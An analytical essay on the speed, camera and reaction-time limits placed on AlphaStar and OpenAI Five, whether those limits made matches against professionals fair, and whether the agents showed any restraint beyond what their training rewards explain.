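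The reading could also go above 792. A counter that measures over a short enough period will show a very high rate during a burst of actions. Twenty-two full orders in one second, for example, would be 3,960 APM over that second. Repeated actions are another possible cause. AlphaStar could ask the game to carry out the same action several times, and because the rule limited "non-duplicate" actions, the extra copies may not have counted towards the 22. Either explanation would fit the Zerg agent, which sometimes passed 1,000 APM. Zerg players often repeat one command many times to produce many cheap units.

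### How fast AlphaStar and its opponents played

Vinyals and colleagues published the speeds of AlphaStar and of human players in games on Battle.net. The middle figure in each group is the 99.9th percentile, the rate that the player stayed below 99.9% of the time:

| Race | AlphaStar's APM: average / 99.9% / maximum | Humans' APM: average / 99.9% / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 554 / 755 | 260 / 789 / 890 |
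| Protoss | 205 / 537 / 621 | 234 / 907 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 / 823 / 1,192 | 317 / 1,663 / 4,199 |

The original chart gives two rows of numbers for each race, and mistaking one for the other would reverse the result. The rows with the lower peaks must be AlphaStar's, because Vinyals and colleagues say in their text that its peaks were substantially lower than those of humans. A second chart, which uses EPM, supports this reading, because leaving out redundant commands should lower the human numbers more:

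| Race | AlphaStar's EPM: average / 99.9% / maximum | Humans' EPM: average / 99.9% / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 487 / 571 | 174 / 671 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 503 / 587 | 165 / 739 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 655 / 823 | 205 / 1,259 / 4,166 |

The human averages fall by 29 to 35% from the first table to the second, and AlphaStar's by only 9 to 19%.

AlphaStar acted less often than human players by the game's ordinary count, both on average and at its peaks. When redundant commands are excluded, its average rate was slightly higher than theirs for all three races, but its peaks were still well below theirs. For Protoss, its average was 13% higher and its 99.9th percentile was 32% lower.

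The human maximums deserve less weight than the percentiles, because nobody makes 4,199 separate decisions a minute, or 70 a second. A player can briefly reach that rate by holding down a key to produce units. Since each repetition may create a unit, the game can count nearly all of them as effective actions.

Even with equal action counts, an agent and a human may not have equal control. Vinyals and colleagues warn that agent actions are hard to compare with human ones, because a computer can carry out a different, precise action at every step.

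### What the camera hid

In the ten games of December 2018, AlphaStar could see everything near its own units and buildings, anywhere on the map, without moving a camera. Vinyals said that DeepMind had allowed this mostly to save computation. A game took about 1,000 agent moves without camera movements, and two or three times as many with them.

MaNa played his live game on 24 January 2019 against a prototype that used an in-game camera, as the ladder agents also did. The camera covered a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. AlphaStar received full details of visible enemy units inside this rectangle. For enemy units outside it but near AlphaStar's own forces, the agent received only their position, owner and a display label, which marked, for example, a building now hidden from view. The agent had to move the camera there to learn a unit's type or health, or to place a building.

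Moving the camera counted as an action, so an AlphaStar agent that checked on a raid at home had fewer actions left for its attack elsewhere. DeepMind wanted this trade-off between looking and acting. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he was interested in how the agent would decide where to look, and whether it would move units to safety when it could not control them well.

The camera still only roughly matched a person's screen. Vinyals told the same outlet that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but he and his colleagues wrote in their paper that only certain actions required the camera, and that the agent could select its own units anywhere on the map. People can do something similar with control groups, but less flexibly. AlphaStar could also aim at distant places more accurately than a person can.

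Close up, AlphaStar was less accurate than a person. It chose targets on a grid of 256 by 256 points that covered the whole map, so zooming in did not make its aim finer. Vinyals estimated that it was precise to about half the width of a medium-sized unit. Vinyals and colleagues did not think the agent exploited its extra abilities in practice. They credited this to the human prior, the tendency towards human-like play that it learned through imitation.

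AlphaStar also received some information that people have to remember or work out, such as the armour upgrades of visible enemies, the time until a unit could attack again, and the presence of units hidden behind others on the screen. The camera limited where the agent could get these details but did not make them harder to read.

### When AlphaStar looked

AlphaStar's reaction delay came from two sources. The first was the time needed to process an observation and send the resulting order to the game, about 110 milliseconds. A diagram by Vinyals and colleagues divides this into delays of 80 and 30 milliseconds. This delay applied only in live games, so the agents' orders arrived a little later there than they had in training.

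The second source was the agent's own choice of how long to wait before its next observation, which AlphaStar made each time it acted. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism in a later benchmark built on the same design. One of an action's seven parts, called the delay, was the number of 45-millisecond game steps to skip. The agent received no new information until those steps had passed. It could skip several seconds while saving up for a building, or look again almost at once during a fight.

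AlphaStar first learned these waits from human games. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the steps in their recordings at which a player did something. This made the games about 12 times shorter, so the players had acted about once every 540 milliseconds. Reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten the waits, and the final AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because many of the recorded players were far weaker than Grandmasters.

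A wait of 370 milliseconds means about 162 observations a minute. Even if AlphaStar had acted on every observation, it would have used only about 60% of the 264 actions a minute it was allowed. The cap therefore mattered mostly in busy moments, when the agent observed and acted more often than usual.

It is tempting to add the two delays and call the sum, 480 milliseconds, AlphaStar's average reaction time. David Silver had done a similar sum for the January version: 250 milliseconds between observations, 50 for the network and 50 for communication with the game, or 350 in all. But an event usually happens partway through a wait. If D is the length of a wait and E denotes an average, an event at a random moment goes unseen for an average of

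$$\frac{E[D^2]}{2\,E[D]}$$

If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, an event would occur on average 185 milliseconds before the wait ended, and processing would bring the average reaction delay to 295 milliseconds. Uneven waits make the delay longer because a random event is more likely to fall in a long wait than in a short one. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370, but the average reaction delay would rise to about 390.

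Neither average describes the agent's behavior in a fight, because it could choose to look more often when it expected trouble. With waits of 100 milliseconds, it would react within 110 to 210 milliseconds, faster than the human figure of 250. If it also acted each time it looked, it could not keep this up for long, since ten actions a second would use up its 22 allowed actions in 2.2 seconds. It would react much more slowly to a surprise attack during a long wait. OpenAI Five looked every 133 milliseconds whether or not anything was happening.

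The changes DeepMind listed for AlphaStar's ladder games were the camera and a stronger limit on how often the agent could act. Scientific American's report that DeepMind had restricted the agent's reflexes before these games is only loosely right. The average wait grew from 250 to 370 milliseconds, but the agent chose its own waits.

### Why the developers set the limits

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's reaction time and action rate mainly to make its games comparable with human ones. Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft was designed for players with limited speed and reactions, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of fairness between people and computers in real-time games, so they settled the conditions with professional players and Blizzard. The professional player TLO, who approved the final conditions,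 was also an author of the paper.

A second reason for the limits was that DeepMind wanted to learn whether an agent could make good decisions, and winning by clicking faster would not have shown this. Vinyals had said that playing at very high APM would make StarCraft useless as a measure of progress. He also told Rock Paper Shotgun that the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible, since an agent that can't control everything has to choose what matters.

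OpenAI gave human likeness as a reason for frameskip and for the change to a 200-millisecond reaction time, but it also wanted faster and cheaper training. The only reason Berner and colleagues give for the one-step lag is saving computation. DeepMind used a looser restriction, the wide view of December 2018, because it needed to save computation.

Neither developer said it set these limits to avoid risk or harm. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that its work on AlphaStar would help make AI systems safer and more robust, but it was referring to the training techniques, not the action cap or the camera.

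## What the limits changed, and whether they made the contests fair

When DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa in January 2019, many viewers concluded that AlphaStar's limits had not made the contest fair. Korzekwa examined their complaint for AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI. Korzekwa expected a quick answer because a replay is just a list of commands, but it was hard to work out which commands mattered.

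### Averages and bursts

AlphaStar's average rate was well below that of both professionals. Critics replied that, despite this average, AlphaStar issued short bursts of precise commands that no person could match, and that these bursts decided the fights. Korzekwa polled friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group about what had decided the matches against MaNa. In the 20 usable answers, AlphaStar's peak APM and its view of the map without a camera ranked highest of 12 possible factors. The respondents rated their knowledge of StarCraft II at 4.6 out of 10 on average, so the poll is better evidence of what bothered viewers than of what won the games.

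In the replay of the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa 270. In their busiest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa 615. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and the building that produces them without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peak came during the fight that probably won it the game, and most of its commands were part of the fighting.

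Professionals make many redundant clicks like MaNa's, perhaps to warm up their fingers or to watch two places at once. Korzekwa tried clicking this way in a game against the built-in computer opponent and averaged 130 APM instead of 50, but played about as well. Useful commands can also take little effort. Serral, the top player at the time, once took 100 actions in ten seconds, which is 600 APM, but about a third came from holding down a key to produce new soldiers.

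The comparison should therefore use the rates that people reach while fighting. Korzekwa took 15 games between professionals, looking for players known for speed, and added AlphaStar's five games against MaNa. From each game Korzekwa recorded about ten peaks, each averaged over five seconds. Roughly half were the game's highest peaks, and the rest came from combat.

| Five-second peak | APM | Commands in five seconds |
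|---|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat, typical | 550–600 | 46–50 |
| Professionals in combat, typical | 200–350 | 17–29 |
| Professionals in combat, highest credible rate | 400–450 | 33–38 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 | 18 |
| Lowest combat peak in an AlphaStar win over MaNa | just under 500 | about 41 |

AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and six times it stayed above 500 APM for more than five seconds. It did this without misclicks or filler actions.

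These measurements are imprecise because Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, and the software placed some events a few seconds too early or too late. The sample may also have missed faster people. But the highest human rates in combat included filler clicks and orders to buildings at home, so they overstate how fast people were controlling their soldiers. A good deal of error would not close the gap, since AlphaStar's combat peak in its slowest win was more than twice that of the slowest winning professional.

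Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but found the question harder to settle than many critics did, because good strategy can partly make up for acting slowly and nobody knew how much.

The table also suggests how DeepMind could base its caps on human statistics and still let AlphaStar do more in a fight than people can. Its cap of 600 APM over five seconds is about what professionals reach outside combat. If the statistics included every click, the cap was partly based on people tapping hotkeys, while AlphaStar could use the whole allowance to control its army. The cap was even looser in practice, because the game can count one AlphaStar action as up to three.

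### Is speed part of the skill?

Some strong players did not think AlphaStar's speed made the matches unfair, because they regarded fast, correct decisions as the skill itself. One former semi-professional, who had also coached the game, pointed to MaNa's redundant clicking. This player argued that if a person's fingers can manage 600 APM, then deciding what to do must be what slows a professional down in a fight. A beginner needs seconds to find a move that a professional finds almost at once, and AlphaStar found it even faster. On this view, losing to AlphaStar was like losing to a computer at speed chess, where people don't blame the loss on slow hands.

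MaNa's clicking is weak evidence for this, because switching between two memorised keys requires no aim. To save a wounded Stalker, a player has to find it in a moving crowd, click on it and then click on a safe spot, and can miss either click. The former player predicted that a program using a mouse with human-like motor control would make largely the same "inhuman" moves. DeepMind did not publish an experiment testing this prediction.

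The same player warned that critics could always find a new objection. If an agent had a fair APM, they could object to its perfect aim, and if it had a virtual mouse, they could object that it took in the whole screen at once. This is true, so the fairness of a match depends on its purpose. Anyone who only wants to find the strongest StarCraft player has no reason to discount speed. DeepMind wanted to know whether an agent could make good decisions, and the matches of December 2018 were a poor test of that because either good decisions or superhuman control could have produced the wins.

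Superhuman control also removes some of the decisions a player has to make, since an agent whose Stalkers beat Immortals has less need to scout or change plans. Korzekwa concluded from the matches that either AI can plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not.

DeepMind later conceded part of the criticism. Vinyals and colleagues call the December 2018 version preliminary and acknowledge that it had no camera and faced looser limits on how often it could act. They do not say that speed decided the matches.

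### TLO's verdict on the later version

The bursts were much smaller after DeepMind tightened the cap for the online games. The highest peak in the replays that Korzekwa attributed to AlphaStar was 380 APM, and it occurred outside combat. Korzekwa checked these games less thoroughly than the earlier ones, and DeepMind's figures later showed some higher peaks, though still well below those of human players.

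In a statement printed by Vinyals and colleagues, TLO said the limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the version in the show match. He called its control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He considered it better than people at some things and worse at others. With the limited camera, it no longer caught everything when he did several things at once, which he thought made it more human-like. Overall, he found it "very fair".

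TLO had played against the early version and had the skill to notice a difference. But he was a member of the AlphaStar team and had advised it on the limits, so he was partly judging his own work. His standard for control was also generous, because a person might in theory make any one of AlphaStar's moves but would find it much harder to make all of them throughout a game.

### The objections that remained

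Liu (2021) built a small-scale copy of the agent for *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, studied 90 of the published replays and came to a less favourable view. One of Liu's objections was that DeepMind should have compared effective actions per minute (EPM), which leave out redundant commands. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar's opponents averaged 247 APM to its 200, but only 154 EPM to its 182. At one moment in one of these games, the human player had 461 APM but only 48 EPM, while AlphaStar had 221 of each. Equal APM therefore favours the player who wastes fewer actions. Liu suggested a cap such as 15 effective actions in any five seconds, or 180 EPM.

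Liu also argued that AlphaStar's camera gave it an advantage, because people often scroll across the map and each scroll counts as an action, whereas AlphaStar always jumped straight to a new place. In the Protoss games, 68% of AlphaStar's actions and 50% of its opponents' were not camera movements. Liu multiplied EPM by these shares and concluded that AlphaStar issued 58% more useful commands per minute than people did. That figure is probably too high. DeepMind had said that the game's APM counter ignores camera movements, and if EPM ignores them too, Liu's calculation removes them twice. AlphaStar's lead would then be only 18%, based on an EPM of 182 against its opponents' 154.

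The objection about precision is harder to answer, because limiting the number of actions does not address it. A person can give the wrong order, select the wrong unit or lose time moving the mouse, while AlphaStar specified its units and target directly. Liu proposed giving agents an error rate, so that perhaps one command in twenty would go wrong, but did not report testing this.

Naming units directly also made StarCraft easier to learn. Liu compared two ways of controlling a simple task, which was to build up a Protoss economy at the start of a game. Working the way people do, an agent needs three actions to put up a building: move the camera, click on a worker and choose a site. Each action has 5 types and 65,536 possible positions, so the number of combinations is

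$$(5 \times 65{,}536)^3 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{16}$$

With the direct controls that AlphaStar used, a single action is enough. There are 4 action types, 64 units and 65,536 positions to choose from, which gives about 17 million combinations, about two billion times fewer than with human-like controls. Liu's test agent learned quickly with the direct controls but made no visible progress with the human-like ones.

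Because exact equality is hard to define, Liu recommended making the agent's mechanical abilities clearly weaker than a person's, so that a win would have to come from better decisions. DeepMind had already run an experiment that indicates how much such a handicap might weaken the agent.

### Training under looser and tighter caps

Vinyals and colleagues trained separate agents under different action limits and compared their strength using Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated agent wins. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map.

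| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Tightening the cap to a quarter of its normal level or less made the agents weaker, as one would expect. Loosening it also weakened them, which Vinyals and colleagues had not expected. Their ratings imply that the agent with the normal cap would beat the agent without one in 59% or 64% of games, depending on which of their two formulas converts the ratings into results.

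The ratings are fairly precise, because each comes from 11,000 games. Luck in those games could still account for perhaps 10 or 20 points, so it could explain the 4-point difference between the normal cap and half of it. The drop of 129 points at double the cap is too large to be luck in the games. But luck can also affect training, so another agent trained under the same cap might have come out stronger or weaker, and Vinyals and colleagues give only one rating for each cap.

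They suggest this is because agents with looser caps focused more on refining micro, the close control of soldiers in a fight, and less on learning varied strategies. This fits their test of strength, which pitted each agent against 57 agents from other training runs, including the 17 with hand-picked strategies. An agent that had perfected one style of fighting would do badly against some of them. Those 57 agents appear to have used the normal cap, so the agents with looser caps lost strength despite being allowed to act faster than their opponents.

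Another possible explanation is that the faster agents had too little practice. Each agent trained for 10 billion steps, where a step is one decision. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues report for their system, that would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the final AlphaStar. An agent that acts twice as often uses up its steps in half as many games, so it faces fewer opponents. Fast play might also take longer to master but eventually produce stronger agents. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how many games each agent played or how longer training affected the ratings.

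Even under the normal cap, the finished agents used a narrow range of strategies. Liu found that AlphaStar's Protoss agent mostly used Adepts, a type of light infantry, and flying Oracles to harass its opponents. The Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a type of artillery, in 93% of its games.

The results for tighter caps are relevant to Liu's proposal to handicap the agent. A limit of 15 effective actions in five seconds would be between about a quarter and two thirds of DeepMind's cap, depending on how many counted actions each AlphaStar command produces. In this experiment, a cap in that range reduced the agent's strength by at most about 120 points, and halving the normal cap barely reduced it. DeepMind could probably have imposed a much stricter limit without weakening the agent much.

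At a quarter of the cap, an agent could reach at most about 198 APM on the game's counter over five seconds, if each action counted as three. That is below the 215 APM that Korzekwa reported for the slowest winning professional. Yet the agent was rated 1,419, far above the 936 of an agent that had only imitated people, so most of what agents learned after imitation did not depend on very fast play. But these ratings come from games against other agents. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how the slower agents would do against professionals, who might find weaknesses that the test opponents did not.

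### Changing the cap after training

The experiment shows how strong an agent becomes if it learns under a given cap from the start, so it does not refute Korzekwa's view that speed won the matches against MaNa. An agent that has already learned to rely on bursts could still lose badly without them. To measure how much speed helped AlphaStar in December 2018, DeepMind would have had to run those same agents under a lower cap, and it did not publish such a test.

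Vinyals and colleagues tested the AlphaStar agent that had only imitated human games by having it play against itself under caps from zero to twice the normal one, without retraining it. They report that the normal cap of 22 actions in five seconds did not affect its performance. An agent that copies people apparently has little use for more actions than that, so the cap restricted mainly the faster play that reinforcement learning might add.

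The tighter cap is therefore a doubtful explanation for AlphaStar's less impressive results on the ladder in 2019. By then AlphaStar also had to use a camera, play on several maps and play against all three races, and it faced different opponents.

### The cost of the camera

Vinyals and colleagues tested the camera restriction separately, again with agents that had only imitated human games. Against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, the agent won 96% of its games without the restriction and 87% with it, so the restriction roughly tripled its losses. In another comparison, extra training on games won by very strong players raised the win rate by the same amount, from 87% to 96%.

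The test probably understates how much the camera matters against people. A good human player can attack in two places because the opponent can't watch both, as TLO did when he noticed that AlphaStar was missing things. A built-in computer opponent is less likely to exploit this weakness on purpose. But reinforcement learning, which the test didn't include, could have taught the agent to use its camera better than the people it copied.

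MaNa's win against the camera version of AlphaStar in January 2019 supports Liu's general point that seeing everything at once was an advantage. According to Liu, DeepMind had said this version was about as strong as the earlier agents, and the win showed otherwise. But one loss can't show that it was weaker, especially as it had trained for less time than the agents that had beaten MaNa.

### Slower reactions in OpenAI Five

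OpenAI gave much less evidence about the effect of limits. The company reported seeing no change in play after slowing OpenAI Five's reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds, and said the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

OpenAI gave no win rates and described no games between a fast and a slow version. In the same announcement, it introduced major changes to the game. OpenAI Five could now place wards, which reveal parts of the map, and fight Roshan, a powerful monster that teams kill for a reward. The pool of heroes grew to 18, and the two teams no longer had to use the same five heroes. With so many changes at once, a modest effect of slower reactions would have been hard to see.

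Later results partly support the claim about teamwork. OpenAI Five beat the world champions with the slower reactions, so it did not need an 80-millisecond response to win. But it had trained for much longer by then, and the extra training could have made up for any disadvantage from the delay. To separate the effects of training and delay, OpenAI would have had to train two agents equally long, one with each delay, and have them play each other.

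### Why ratings say little about risk

All of DeepMind's tests measured strength, either as a rating or as a win rate, and neither shows how willing an agent was to take risks. In the simple model of winning, the chance of victory depends on the expected lead divided by the spread of outcomes. An agent with an expected lead of 0.5 and a spread of 1 wins 69% of its games, and so does an agent with a lead of 1 and a spread of 2. The second agent takes much more risk, but both would have the same rating.

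Liu claims most directly that the limits shaped AlphaStar's aggression. After watching the replays, Liu thought that AlphaStar would not have chosen some of its "overly aggressive tactics" if its control had been less accurate. In one game, a human player's Zerglings ran at AlphaStar's Probes, the Protoss workers. Liu thought a sensible person would have retreated. AlphaStar fought back with the Probes, withdrawing each badly hurt one to the minerals while the others kept fighting, and lost none. To do the same, a person would have had to pick individual workers out of an overlapping crowd and move the mouse back and forth across the screen for every order, within a few seconds.

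The example shows that a risky choice for a person can be fairly safe for an agent with perfect aim. AlphaStar would plausibly have learned to retreat if its aim had been worse, because self-play would have punished failed defences, but Liu did not train an agent with worse aim to test this.

Tighter limits could make an agent more cautious or more aggressive. If a low action cap makes it harder to save wounded soldiers, an attacker loses more of them. But the defender also has fewer actions, and may suffer more if it has to respond in several places. Slow reactions mainly hurt the side taken by surprise, and the attacker chooses when to strike. An agent that trains against equally slow copies of itself might therefore learn to attack more often. Which effect is larger probably depends on the game and the kind of attack.

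DeepMind could have tested whether the caps affected aggression by recording when agents under each cap first attacked, how much of their army they sent and how often they lost the game soon afterwards. Replays from December 2018 and from the ladder are public, and the agents in them played under different caps. But between the two sets, DeepMind also changed the camera, the training league and the length of training, so a difference in aggression would not show the effect of the cap.

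### How later agents were limited

Not all later StarCraft agents faced stricter limits. SCC, an agent by Wang and colleagues, beat professionals in June 2020. Liu reports that it averaged between 250 and 400 APM and estimates its EPM at about 295, far above AlphaStar's 182. The estimate is rough, because Liu took the middle of the range and assumed that SCC wasted the same share of its actions as AlphaStar. Liu also thought, judging from its videos, that SCC played without a camera. If so, its wins over professionals are open to the same objections as AlphaStar's wins in December 2018.

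Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been slower than people even without an imposed limit. The blog post *Ultra Instinct* (2025) put the time a typical model took to begin its answer at about 500 milliseconds, or 200 to 400 for smaller models, which allows one or two responses a second. The agents could partly compensate by giving several commands in one response, but they would still react late to a surprise. Faster models have a shorter delay, so developers can't rely on it as a permanent substitute for a limit.

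Slow responses matter less when the opponents are weak. Downing (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. World of Warcraft runs in real time, but new players mostly fight computer-controlled creatures. The model read the raw data that the game's server sent instead of looking at the screen, and it took quest information from database files. This is further from human play than AlphaStar's camera was, but nobody claimed a fair win over a human opponent.

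Elon Musk proposed much stricter conditions for a match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the world's best team at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. In a post on 25 November 2025, quoted in *TLoL* (2025), he said Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with eyesight no better than normal human vision, and could react and click no faster than a human. *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Musk expected Grok 5 to be able to play any game.

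The camera rule would remove the advantage that Liu objected to most, since Grok would have to find its targets in an image as people do. The click rule is less clear, because "no faster than human" could refer to a professional's average, to the bursts of filler clicks at quiet moments or to the much lower rates that people reach in a fight. Korzekwa's measurements show that these rates differ widely in StarCraft. Neither of Musk's two conditions limits how accurately Grok could click.

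Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted the challenge and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. In December 2025, Outlook Respawn's *Faker confident that T1 can beat Musk's Grok 5 AI* reported that T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team could win the match in 2026. No result seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the match is still planned. In September, *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (Allan, 2026) still described Grok 4.7 as xAI's new model, so the challenge may have been on hold pending Grok 5.

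## Whether either agent held back more than winning required

AlphaStar's action caps do not show what it would have declined to do without them. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind looked for restraint, meaning holding back to avoid harm or risk that the training reward did not count. The only evidence is that observers noticed that the agents did not do certain things, and each of these omissions could have an explanation other than restraint.

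### How restraint would show

Suppose an agent chooses action a when it could have chosen a more harmful action b. Let J be the total it could expect from everything its training rewarded or penalised. There are then three possibilities:

| Comparison | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| J(a) is higher than J(b) | The training reward explains the choice |
| J(a) equals J(b) | Possibly restraint that costs nothing |
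| J(a) is lower than J(b) | Possibly restraint at a cost, possibly a mistake |

For OpenAI Five, J includes points for gold and health, so a choice can raise J while lowering the chance of winning. Such a choice belongs in the first row, because the agent gave up some chance of winning to gain points, not to spare anyone.

Training moves the agent towards choices with a higher expected total reward, J, so an agent that held back when this lowered J would tend to stop doing so. When two actions have the same J, training does not favour either. Such ties should have been fairly common for AlphaStar in decided games, since its reward depended mainly on the result, but rare for OpenAI Five, which gained or lost reward almost continuously.

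A tie is still not enough, because the harm has to be the reason for the choice. An experimenter could check this by removing the harm and leaving everything else the same. If the agent still chose a, the harm was not the reason.

An agent's restraint could show in attacks it did not make, games it had already won, abilities it did not use, and losses that did not affect its reward.

### Attacks not made

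In its later form, OpenAI Five avoided fights when it was behind, which either good strategy or the discount on future rewards could explain.

OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by saving positions in which the agent was behind and playing each one out many times, forcing the agent to attack in half the games and to farm in the other half. If attacking won less often, avoiding the fight was good play. If attacking won more often but earned fewer points, the shaped reward was responsible for the agent avoiding the fight. About 1,400 games of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in the chance of winning from 30% to 35%.

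If an agent held back when attacking would have won more often and earned more points, it might not have learned how good the attack was. Berner and colleagues had a small network that estimated the chance of winning from the agent's internal state, which could help to check this. If the estimate regularly rose when someone forced the agent to attack, this explanation would be less convincing.

OpenAI's agents once missed an opportunity out of something like caution. Killing the monster Roshan gives a team the Aegis, an item that brings a dead hero back to life. Gaining it was worth 5 points to every hero, as many as winning the game, before the reduction for game time. Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill Roshan. Berner and colleagues explain that by the time the agents were strong enough, they had already learned never to approach it.

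The agents avoided Roshan because they had not explored enough. Avoiding him made sense while they were too weak to fight him, but they kept doing it after they had become strong enough, which lost them points as well as chances to win. OpenAI dealt with the problem by setting Roshan's health randomly between zero and full in training games, so that some of the fights were easy.

AlphaStar's nearest equivalent came in its loss to MaNa in January 2019. While ahead, it gave up a chance to win by repeatedly bringing its army home to defend its base against a single transport. It had raided MaNa's workers earlier in the game, so it had no general reluctance to do damage. Repeating MaNa's transport raids with an empty transport would show whether the agent was responding to the danger or had only learned a bad habit.

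### Games already won

OpenAI Five had good reason to keep attacking after a game was practically decided. At a 95% chance of winning, the result is worth 4.5 points on average to each hero. With the final reward horizon of 840 seconds, delaying an immediate win by one minute lowers that value by about 7%, or 0.31 points. Twenty minutes into a game, one death lowers each hero's reward by about 0.07 points if the team shares its rewards fully, leaving aside lost health and the enemy's bounty. A minute's delay therefore reduces reward by about as much as four deaths, although the heroes could earn some of it back by farming.

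The agent's behaviour against OG fits this incentive. In the first game, it gave its chance of winning as 95% and went straight on to destroy the barracks in the middle lane. The game lasted about another 19 minutes, but OG was still defending its base, and no published account describes the agent passing up a quicker finish. OpenAI could have tested whether the agent was easing off by starting copies of it from the same position and forcing some of them to attack at once.

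AlphaStar had no such incentive, because a late win was worth as much as an early one. Once it was certain to win, many different actions would have led to the same result, so the penalty for departing from human play would have had more influence on which one it chose. AlphaStar should then have finished off a beaten opponent about as quickly as the people it imitated did, and any restraint it showed would have come from them. DeepMind could have tested this by training AlphaStar to imitate games that ended differently.

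The replays offer little evidence about whether either agent held back, because human players usually concede once they are clearly beaten, which ends the game just when an agent could start to ease off. A better test would use an opponent that never concedes and count the workers AlphaStar killed after its estimated chance of winning passed 99%.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, did accept smaller winning margins, but this is weak evidence of restraint. In Go, players compete to surround territory, and the one with more points wins. Someone on a Go site had explained that AlphaGo would choose a move that wins by 1 point 90% of the time over one that wins by 10 points 80% of the time. Irpan (2016) objected that the margin is not part of AlphaGo's goal. Points count only as a means of winning, so the choice is between a 90% and an 80% chance of winning.

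A program trained to win by as much as possible would choose the second move instead. If every loss in this example were by 1 point, the second move would have an average margin of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the first.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then widely considered the world's best player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* suggested that a safer strategy might explain the score. It also reported DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis's view that AlphaGo was built to win, not to win by a lot. This matches the win-probability model, in which a leader gives up some of its expected lead to narrow the spread of outcomes.

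But safety does not explain all of AlphaGo's small margins. Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often saw the winning side waste points near the end. It might lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves to go and win by half a point, even though giving up those points had not made the win any safer.

Those moves meet part of the standard for restraint, because they did AlphaGo no harm and left its opponent with a better score. But there is no sign that AlphaGo made them for the opponent's sake. A program that is not rewarded for keeping spare points will lose some by accident. AlphaGo was not rewarded for limiting the size of a defeat either, and in the game it lost to Lee Sedol in 2016, it played some apparently terrible moves once it was behind. Go programs trained to maximise their margin reportedly play much more ruthlessly when they are ahead,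 so the points AlphaGo gave up seem to be a result of its reward.

### Abilities left unused

OpenAI Five could choose which of the four frames in each step to act on, but it did not learn to use this option. This is unsurprising, since waiting for the last frame would have added 100 milliseconds to its reaction time.

The agent may also have given up on the option too early. Berner and colleagues warn that an agent can quickly learn never to take a new action and so miss the few situations where it would help. Training the agent on a task where an action works on only one of the four frames would show whether it could learn precise timing at all. Restraint is not a plausible explanation, because acting on the first frame does no less harm than acting on the third.

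AlphaStar's extra abilities, accurate aim at distant places and free selection of units, could have given it an unfair advantage. It apparently did not exploit them, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human prior.

Their evidence for this is thin. They cite TLO's statement, which mentions neither ability. Liu, by contrast, thought a person could hardly have matched the way AlphaStar rescued its hurt workers.

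If AlphaStar did neglect these abilities, imitation is enough to explain it. People don't have the abilities, so their games contain few examples, and training penalised AlphaStar for departing from what it had learned from those games. That penalty is part of J. The abilities may also have been of little use, since AlphaStar lacked details about enemy units outside its camera.

DeepMind could have told these explanations apart by removing the penalty late in training and counting precise orders outside the camera view. A rise in these orders would mean that the human prior had held AlphaStar back, while no change would suggest that the orders were not worth giving. DeepMind trained agents without the penalty, but it published only how strong they were, not how they played. Concern for fairness would be a separate explanation, and AlphaStar had no reward for being fair.

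The monitoring layer capped AlphaStar's action rate, so its low peaks aren't evidence of restraint either. But the cap doesn't explain why AlphaStar also acted less than it was allowed to on average. It may have been saving actions for fights, repeating pauses it had learned from people, or waiting because there was nothing useful to do. DeepMind also trained agents without a cap, and how often they acted in quiet periods would help to decide between these explanations. If they acted much more often than AlphaStar, it was probably saving actions for fights.

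Irpan thought OpenAI Five's reactions in the match against OG looked more believable than before, more like those of a player with very good mechanics than superhuman ones. He guessed that OpenAI had added a fixed delay between choosing an action and carrying it out. He was essentially right, since the agent's orders reached the game one step late and the agent could not switch that delay off.

### Losses the reward did not count

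OpenAI Five took some care to keep its heroes alive, but this was part of its goal. Its reward penalised deaths and lost health, and also subtracted 2 points from every hero when the team's courier died.

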